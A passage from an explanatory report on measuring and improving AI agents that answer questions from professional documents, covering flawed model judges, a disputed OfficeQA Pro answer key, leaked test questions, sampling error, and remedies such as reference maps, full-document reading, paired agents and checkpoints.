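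The rubric can also hide a serious error. Accuracy made up half of the grade, and relevance, clarity and terminology together made up the other half. An answer with the lowest mark for accuracy and full marks for everything else would get 3 out of 5.

Judging why an agent failed is harder than judging whether it failed. Wang and colleagues report agreement as kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. Two human experts had a kappa of 0.61 on the causes of failure in 40 runs, and the model judge had a kappa of 0.84 with the human labels. If chance would produce 50% agreement, these values mean about 80% and 92% agreement. The higher figure doesn't make the model more reliable than the experts, because where the experts disagree, there is no settled cause for the model to match.

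High overall agreement can also hide a weak spot, such as the ShellBench judge's poor record on safety failures.

### When the answer key is wrong

In *SOTA results on Databricks OfficeQA*, Bozhinov, of the software company Parsewise, disputes 15 of OfficeQA Pro's 133 answers. Bozhinov says that later bulletins, some published more than ten years after the originals, contain revised figures that lead to different answers. In results published on 4 July 2026, Parsewise's system got 78 questions right by the official key (58.65%). Counting its answers to the 15 disputed questions as correct raises this to 93 (69.92%).

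The way Databricks checked the answers makes the claim plausible. A second annotator first answered each question from the same pages its author had used, so this check could not reveal a revision in another bulletin. Reviewers later examined questions on which AI agents gave conflicting answers, and corrected the answer key where an agent was right. Agents are bad at finding revisions, and this second check would miss any revision that all of them overlooked.

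Under the test's instructions, agents should use the latest revision unless the question specifies a date or document. If Bozhinov is right, the answer key contradicts this rule on 15 questions. An agent that followed the instructions perfectly would then score at most 88.7%, while one that stopped at the first figure would get credit for its mistake.

Bozhinov writes that Parsewise is working with Databricks to verify the revisions. Databricks does not mention the dispute in its August announcement of the second test. Until someone independent checks the 15 answers, small differences between high scores on the first test mean little.

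### Leaked questions

A model can also do well because it has seen the questions. Databricks published OfficeQA Pro's questions on GitHub with the answers and links to the source documents. The researchers acknowledge this risk, though in March none of the models with web search referred to that page. A later model could still find the page or have been trained on it.

A tester can look for leaks by asking the questions without the documents or web access. A sharp rise in that score from one generation of models to the next would suggest that the newer models remember the answers. The tester can also alter a figure in a copy of the documents. An agent that still gives the original answer either remembers it or has failed to read the page. Databricks recommends using its second test to check results from its first, but it has published both.

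### Small samples and single runs

Many of the tests in this field run each task only once. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate two sources of uncertainty in the resulting average. One is the agent's variation from run to run. The other is that the tester happened to choose these tasks and not others. With M tasks and N runs of each:

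variance of the average = (variance between tasks + average variance of one run / N) / M

Extra runs shrink only the second term. In one of their examples, an agent succeeds 20% of the time on three-quarters of all tasks and 80% of the time on the rest, for an average of 35%. The formula gives these standard errors, and the measured average will usually fall within two of them of the true one:

| Test | Standard error |
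|---|---|
| 100 tasks, one run each | 4.8 points |
| 100 tasks, five runs each | 3.2 points |
| 100 tasks, unlimited runs | 2.6 points |
| 500 tasks, one run each | 2.1 points |

A firm limited to 500 runs should test more tasks if it wants an accurate average, but it has to repeat tasks to learn how consistent the agent is. Neither approach helps if the tasks are unlike the firm's own work.

Comparing two setups on the same tasks reduces the uncertainty. In the invented diagnosis, parsing raised the score from 45 to 60 out of 100. If the two scores came from different sets of tasks, the margin of error on the 15-point gain would be nearly 14 points either way. If they came from the same tasks, and parsing fixed 20 reviews and spoiled five, the margin would be about nine points.

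Missing runs can distort a score as well. In a trial by Khanal and colleagues, three models on free accounts hit their daily limits after finishing the short tasks but before reaching the long ones. This inflated their success rates by up to 15%.

### Tests from firms that sell the remedy

Databricks, LlamaIndex, Nomic and Harvey built tests of problems their products address. They have the documents and customers to build good tests, and few others have paid for such work. They also choose the questions, the competing products and the settings.

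Parsewise advertises an error rate 29% lower than the next-best system's on OfficeQA Pro. The figure matches the result of counting the 15 disputed answers as correct for Parsewise while scoring Claude Fable 5 on the official key. Nobody appears to have rescored Fable 5's answers in the same way. When both are scored on the official key, Parsewise leads by one question, 78 to 77.

A firm's test design can also make its own product look less useful. Databricks built OfficeQA Pro by having two agents answer 246 questions using text from its parser, then removing the 113 that both got right. The harder test may therefore be missing the questions that the parser helped with most, so the measured benefit of parsing may be too small.

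## Which remedies work, and by how much?

Once a test shows where an agent fails, a firm can choose a remedy for that failure. Each remedy in the table leaves other failures unfixed.

| Remedy | Failure it addresses | Failure it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Better parsing | Conversion loses or scrambles text | The agent never opens the page |
| A map of references | Search misses a page that another page points to | The software doesn't recognise the reference |
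| Reading everything | Search misses any page | The model overlooks a fact in a long text |
| Two agents with different access | One agent misreads or misses something | Both agents make the same mistake |
| Answers tied to page regions | The reviewer can't find the evidence | The evidence is incomplete |
| Checkpoints | Early errors spread through a long task | The check doesn't notice the error |

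Better parsing raised scores by 6 to 20 points on the full archive of Treasury Bulletins. On construction documents, tools that made the text easier to search helped with some tasks but not with callouts.

### Following references automatically

A reference map records the cross-references between clauses, notes and drawing details before anyone asks a question. Software gives each item an entry, looks for phrases such as "see clause 2.4", and links the entry to the place mentioned. When a search returns a clause, the system also fetches whatever the clause refers to.

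A tool described in *Can LLMs help find Ambiguities in Protocol Specifications?* (2026) keeps following references from one clause of a telecoms standard to the next, like the Thai-law component described earlier. Two clauses may refer to each other, so the tool has to detect loops. If something is still missing, the model can make one request for more sections from the table of contents.

An agent following references forward would still miss Amendment 3. But the software reads the amendment while building the map, so it can flag clause 2.4 as changed by a later document.

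*Knowledge Graph RAG* (Chakraborty and Guha, 2026) proposes a "supersedes" link between a clause and its replacement. In the paper's example, a 2020 contract requires Grade 25 concrete for a railway station, a 2022 amendment changes this to Grade 30, and a 2024 addendum raises it to Grade 40. An ordinary search returns all three, while the proposed system starts at the old clause and follows the links to the newest one.

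They explain how the example should work but report no test of it. They tested the map on 20 questions about US federal regulations. Ordinary embedding search produced five complete answers, and the map produced 19. The test is very small, and it measures accuracy as the share of words in the answer that also appear in the source, which rewards copying.

### How much does a reference map help?

A map of cross-references can greatly increase the number of linked passages an agent finds. *DeepSpecs* (Manvattira, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested one on standards for 5G mobile networks, using a program that finds references by their standard wording and looks up each clause by its number. The program found 71% of the references that experts considered helpful, while an existing telecoms search system found 23%. About four in five of the passages it gave the model were unhelpful.

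Other tests show much smaller gains. *Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) collected 876 real questions about South Korean fire-safety rules. One is about how to measure a floor when deciding whether it counts as "windowless", which affects the equipment it needs. The fire-safety decree sets the test but takes its definition of floor area from a building decree. Reranking the search results using such links raised the share of relevant provisions in the top ten from 48.7% to 53.3% with one embedding model, but only from 53.8% to 54.7% with a stronger one.

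The choice of baseline can also exaggerate the effect of a map. In *LEGO* (2026), a legal search system with a graph (a network of linked provisions) found 72.5% of the relevant provisions in its top eight results, compared with 28.0% for a basic system. But plain embedding search of the civil code found 68.4%, so most of the improvement came without the graph.

Even a large map of the law can be incomplete. *Verifiable Retrieval for Legal Reasoning through Structure-driven Knowledge Graph* (2026) describes a map of German federal law with 168,000 entries and 22,000 cross-references. It covers 90.3% of the provisions cited in a set of federal court cases. The remaining provisions are outside the map or can't be retrieved, so an agent that followed every link would still not reach them.

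An agent that searches repeatedly can find some of the same evidence as a graph method without using a graph. *Read the Route* (2026) compares methods on questions that need several linked facts. On the hardest of its three tests, a single embedding search found 69.3% of the necessary passages in its top five results, an established graph method found 74.5%, and a model that alternated between reasoning and ordinary search found 78.4%. The paper's own graph method found the most, at 82.9%. On the other two tests, the model that alternated between reasoning and search was about one percentage point behind the established graph method.

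Giving an agent a graph as an extra tool can even make it worse. Chen, Razkenari and colleagues (2026), in *Is GraphRAG Needed?*, tested this with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on a medical database of 129,000 entries:

| Method | First answer correct | Average tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| Agent with document search | 68.8% | 237,000 |
| Agent with document search and a graph tool | 60.6% | 466,000 |
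| One search, with each entry's direct links written below its text | 69.7% | Not reported |

Judging by the percentages, the test had 109 questions, so the agent got nine fewer right with the graph tool, and the top two methods differ by one correct answer. In another version, the agent searched more widely and found 94.4% of the correct entries instead of 83.8%, but its first answer was correct only 54.1% of the time. In a related analysis, the entries the model overlooked tended to appear later in the text it received.

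Writing the links into the text is therefore a sensible first step. In the clinic's folder, software could add "Amendment 3: for 60 read 90" below clause 2.4 before anyone searches, so that the agent would find the change whenever it found the clause.

In a related method, a model writes a description of each chunk. Jalocha and Michelsen found that this did not harm searches that need no cross-reference. They cite Anthropic, which introduced the method and reported that the descriptions reduced failed searches by 35% with embedding search alone, by 49% with keyword search added, and by 67% when another model also reranked the results.

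### Reading everything instead of searching

If the whole folder fits in the context window, the agent doesn't have to search. In their factorial experiment on construction inspection, Samsami and Sayed compared searching with supplying the full text. The same models answered the same questions with no documents, with the five best-matching passages, and with the full text of the relevant document.

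Supplying the text worked well, whether as retrieved passages or full documents. Retrieved passages reduced the share of factually unacceptable answers from between 56% and 64% without documents to between 7% and 19%. Answers based on full documents scored slightly higher than those based on passages, by an average of 0.14 points out of five, but the difference was statistically significant for only one model. Full documents also used about 35 times as many tokens, roughly 31,000 per question instead of 900.

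The experiment was too easy to settle whether search or full documents work better for a project folder. The search covered only the document that contained the answer, so the system never had to find the right file. For 66 of the 70 questions, the document stated the answer directly. The longest document, a 247-page manual, exceeded the models' practical limits, so it was missing from the full-document results. A current model with a one-million-token window could hold it.

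In *Inject or Navigate?*, Hany, ElSheraey and colleagues (2026) compared the methods on six contract documents totaling 163,000 tokens. Their company, Syntheia, sells an index for such documents. A model judged whether each method's answers matched the reference answers as well as the answers from reading everything did. The token counts and costs cover 20 questions, including two that the documents can't answer.

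| Method | Tied with reading everything | Input tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read everything | – | 3.26 million | $1.61 |
| Choose clauses from an index, then follow their references | 18 of 18 | 2.03 million | $1.21 |
| Embedding search with reranking | 16 of 18 | 0.19 million | $0.64 |

A tie can mean that both answers were wrong. Even with 18 ties out of 18, the true tie rate could be as low as 81%. Embedding search lost twice, both times on questions that draw on several cross-referenced clauses, as expected if it missed linked text. But the researchers did not test the index without its links, so the links may not explain the index's better result.

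Reading every document in full can be the cheapest option when the set is small. Providers often charge less to reread text that they have recently stored, and in this study the discount was 90%. At that discount, full reading costs less per question than search if the documents total less than ten times the length of the passages a search would return. The search here returned about 9,400 tokens, so the limit was about 94,000. The stored copy expires after five minutes, so the discount helps a lawyer who asks 20 questions in one sitting more than one who asks three today and two tomorrow.

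For door 214, full reading would include Amendment 3, but the model would still have to recognize that "2.4: for 60 read 90" applies to the door. Hany and colleagues' instructions include the rule that a later amendment overrides the original. Any firm can easily add this rule to its own instructions, though the study didn't measure its effect.

### Comparing two agents' answers

Two agents that read a document in different ways may make different mistakes. *EviSearch* (Ahuja, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to fill in a table of 133 values from each report of a prostate cancer trial. One agent receives the full text and all the page images. The other has to search the text and can't see the figures. A third agent extracts the values itself before seeing the other two agents' answers, then chooses the final values.

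| Arrangement | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Agent that reads everything | 89.7% |
| Agent that searches | 92.3% |
| Reconciled answers | 91.7% |
| The better of the two agents' answers, chosen with the answer key | 93.2% |
| Reconciled answers, after a person reviews 15.6% of the values | 95.2% |

Reconciling the two agents' answers scored no higher than using the agent that searched alone. Even a perfect choice between their answers would have added less than one point, because the agents often failed on the same values. Clearer definitions of the values, along with notes on how to find them, helped more, raising the reconciled score from 89.9% to 91.7%.

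Disagreement between the two agents was more useful for deciding what a person should check. The system flags values on which the agents differ or which a separate verifier can't confirm. In an average report, a reviewer would check about 21 flagged values out of 133 and find mistakes in about six. Checking the same number of the searching agent's values at random would raise that agent's accuracy to only 93.5%.

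The 95.2% figure holds only if the reviewer corrects every mistake in the flagged values, which is optimistic because professionals often accept wrong answers from AI. The flags also missed about 60% of the errors. For example, if both agents relied on the old clause 2.4, they would agree on 60 minutes, so nobody would check that value.

The paper gives no cost per report. The system uses an open model that runs on a single high-end graphics processor, and processing a report through a hosting provider takes about five minutes.

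### Linking an answer to its place on the page

EviSearch also highlights the evidence for each value on the original page. It found a region to highlight for 99.1% of the values. For 73% of the numerical values, the highlight contained every number. Most of the other numerical values, such as percentages the agent had calculated, did not appear on the cited page.

Seeing the original next to the extracted value should make it easier for a reviewer to catch a misread figure, but Ahuja and colleagues did not measure whether the highlights made reviewers faster or more accurate. Like a page citation, a highlight on the old clause 2.4 would not show that the clause had been amended.

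Using a model to check values against the cited page can remove correct ones. In one version of EviSearch, the verifier could block any value it failed to confirm, and 53% of the values it removed were correct. EviSearch now treats a failed check as a warning instead of removing the value.

### How much can checkpoints help?

A checkpoint is a point in a long task where a person or program checks the work so far, which can stop an early mistake from affecting everything that follows. Without checks, an agent that is 99% reliable at each step completes a 100-step task about 37% of the time.

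Now divide the task into ten blocks of ten steps. After each block, a check catches 80% of faulty blocks, and the agent retries each of those once:

1. A block is correct at the first attempt with probability 0.99^10, or 0.904. It is faulty with probability 0.096.
2. The check catches the fault with probability 0.8, so the agent retries a block 7.6% of the time.
3. The retry succeeds with probability 0.904, which adds 0.069 to the block's chance of success.
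4. Each block therefore ends up correct with probability 0.974, and all ten do with probability 0.974^10, or about 76%.

The retries add fewer than eight steps to an average run, so most of the extra work is the checking. Frequent checks also matter, because a single check at the end, with the same 80% catch rate and one retry of the whole task, would raise the success rate to only 55%.

The calculation assumes that each retry is independent of earlier attempts. But an agent that misread a scanned figure may well misread it again, as some models did with items in the office-work tests. The table shows how much this affects the result.

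| Arrangement, with a check every ten steps | All 100 steps correct |
|---|---|
| Each retry is a fresh attempt | 76% |
| Half of the retries repeat the mistake | 53% |
| Every retry repeats the mistake | 37% |
| A person correctly repairs every block that the check catches | 82% |

The checkpoints help only if a retry avoids the mistake or the agent stops and asks for help. Each retry should therefore change something, for example by reading the page image instead of the extracted text, or by using a different model.

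The quality of the check matters just as much. If the check caught only 40% of faulty blocks, roughly the share of errors that EviSearch flagged, the success rate with fresh retries would be 53%. False alarms also lower the success rate, because the agent may replace good work with bad. If the check caught 80% of faulty blocks but also rejected 10% of correct ones, success would fall from 76% to 70%.

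These figures are arithmetic, not measurements. There appears to be no published measurement of how much checkpoints improve document reviews.

### Choosing what people check

The last row of the table shows why human review can be worthwhile even when the reviewer sees little of the work. The reviewer would repair fewer than one block per run on average, and the remaining failures would come from mistakes that the check missed.

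People can also check the results that many later steps depend on. For example, before an agent reviews 200 doors, the architect could check its list of the documents in force. That list may be only a page long, but an amendment missing from it could lead to the same mistake on dozens of doors. None of these studies measured how much choosing review points this way helps.

A firm can also give agents only the tasks that people can check quickly. Suppose a review takes a person 60 minutes, and the person has to redo it from scratch whenever the agent gets it wrong. If the agent is right 27% of the time, as the best model was on Harvey's legal memos, using it saves time only if checking takes less than about 16 minutes. If it is right 84% of the time, the limit is about 50 minutes.

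This assumes that the check finds every mistake, which is much more realistic for some tasks than for others. If the agent is asked to find the clause on fire resistance, the architect can check its answer by reading that clause, which takes a minute. But to check the agent's claim that no other document changes the clause, the architect may have to repeat the whole search.

### Domain tools or stronger general models?

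Some developers argue that professional work needs tools built for the field, while others expect stronger general models to make such tools unnecessary. Manvattira and colleagues varied both the tools and the model. The table shows how often a judge preferred each system's answers to 573 questions about 5G over those GPT-4o wrote without documents.

| Model | No documents | Existing telecoms search | DeepSpecs |
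|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 34.4% | 67.3% | 71.2% |
| GPT-4o | 50% (by definition) | 62.5% | 68.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 73.6% | 82.9% | 88.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 87.2% | 93.7% | 95.4% |

GPT-4.1 without documents did much better than GPT-4o with DeepSpecs. This supports the case for stronger models, although GPT-4.1's answers were also longer, which may have influenced the judge. Every model still improved when it had the documents, then gained only two to six more points with DeepSpecs.

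A model working from memory is also likely to do better on public 5G standards than on a private project it has never seen. In Samsami and Sayed's experiment, retrieved passages raised the score for one bridge project's drawings by 2.37 points out of five, but the score for a widely published safety guide by only 0.55.

Stronger models reduce the need for a reference map on some questions but not on others. *Do We Still Need GraphRAG?* (Fan, Xue and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary embedding search with the best of five graph methods, using agents built on two sizes of the same model. The graph's average advantage was 7.8 points with the smaller model and 7.2 with the larger one. On MuSiQue, a test whose questions require linking several facts, the advantage rose from 19.8 points to 23.4. Both models were small and old by current standards, so a frontier model may need less help from a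 graph.

A specialised model can also be less safe than a general one. Chae and colleagues found that models adapted to fire-safety law were more likely to invent an answer when a necessary provision was missing. A firm that trains its own model should test whether it flags a missing document.

*IFCMemoryBench* (Du, Vosseler and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 143 questions about digital building models and concludes that they need memory designed for the field. To answer, an agent has to combine the building model with facts that users mentioned in earlier conversations, such as a corrected room schedule. With the best general-purpose memory system, the agent answered 32.4% of the questions correctly, and accuracy stayed below 60% even with a stronger agent. However, the study tested only general-purpose systems, so it does not show that specialised memory would do better.

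These results favour starting with a strong general model and well-parsed documents, then adding specialised tools to address failures that remain in the firm's own tests. The most elaborate tools often brought small gains, and sometimes none. Simple additions, such as a note under clause 2.4 that Amendment 3 changes it, supply information that even the best model can't work out from the clause alone.
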